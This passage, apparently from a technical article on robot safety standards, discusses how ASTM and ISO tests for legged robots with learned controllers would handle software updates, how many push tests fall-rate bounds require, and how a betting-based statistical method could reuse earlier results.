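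The ASTM and ISO 25785-1 projects have not yet settled how they will treat updates. ISO describes the tests in 18646-5 as mainly for the complete machine, which suggests that a result applies to one combination of hardware and software. For a learned controller, that would mean repeating the tests whenever the network weights, gains, observer settings or firmware change. Chen and Weng withheld the Go2's firmware version, so nobody else can tell which software they tested.

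A team that updates its policy every week and repeats the full test each time needs 50 clean pushes a week to keep a 5.8% bound, or about 3,000 for a 0.1% bound. The betting method could reduce the number of pushes needed for some measures. Its bank can contain any prediction, so the old version's results could be added as one more simulator to guide the bets on the new version. If the update changed little, the interval for a measure such as position error would narrow quickly. After a large change, the method would rely less on the old results, and the certificate would still be valid. For falls, however, the minimum number of clean pushes stays the same.
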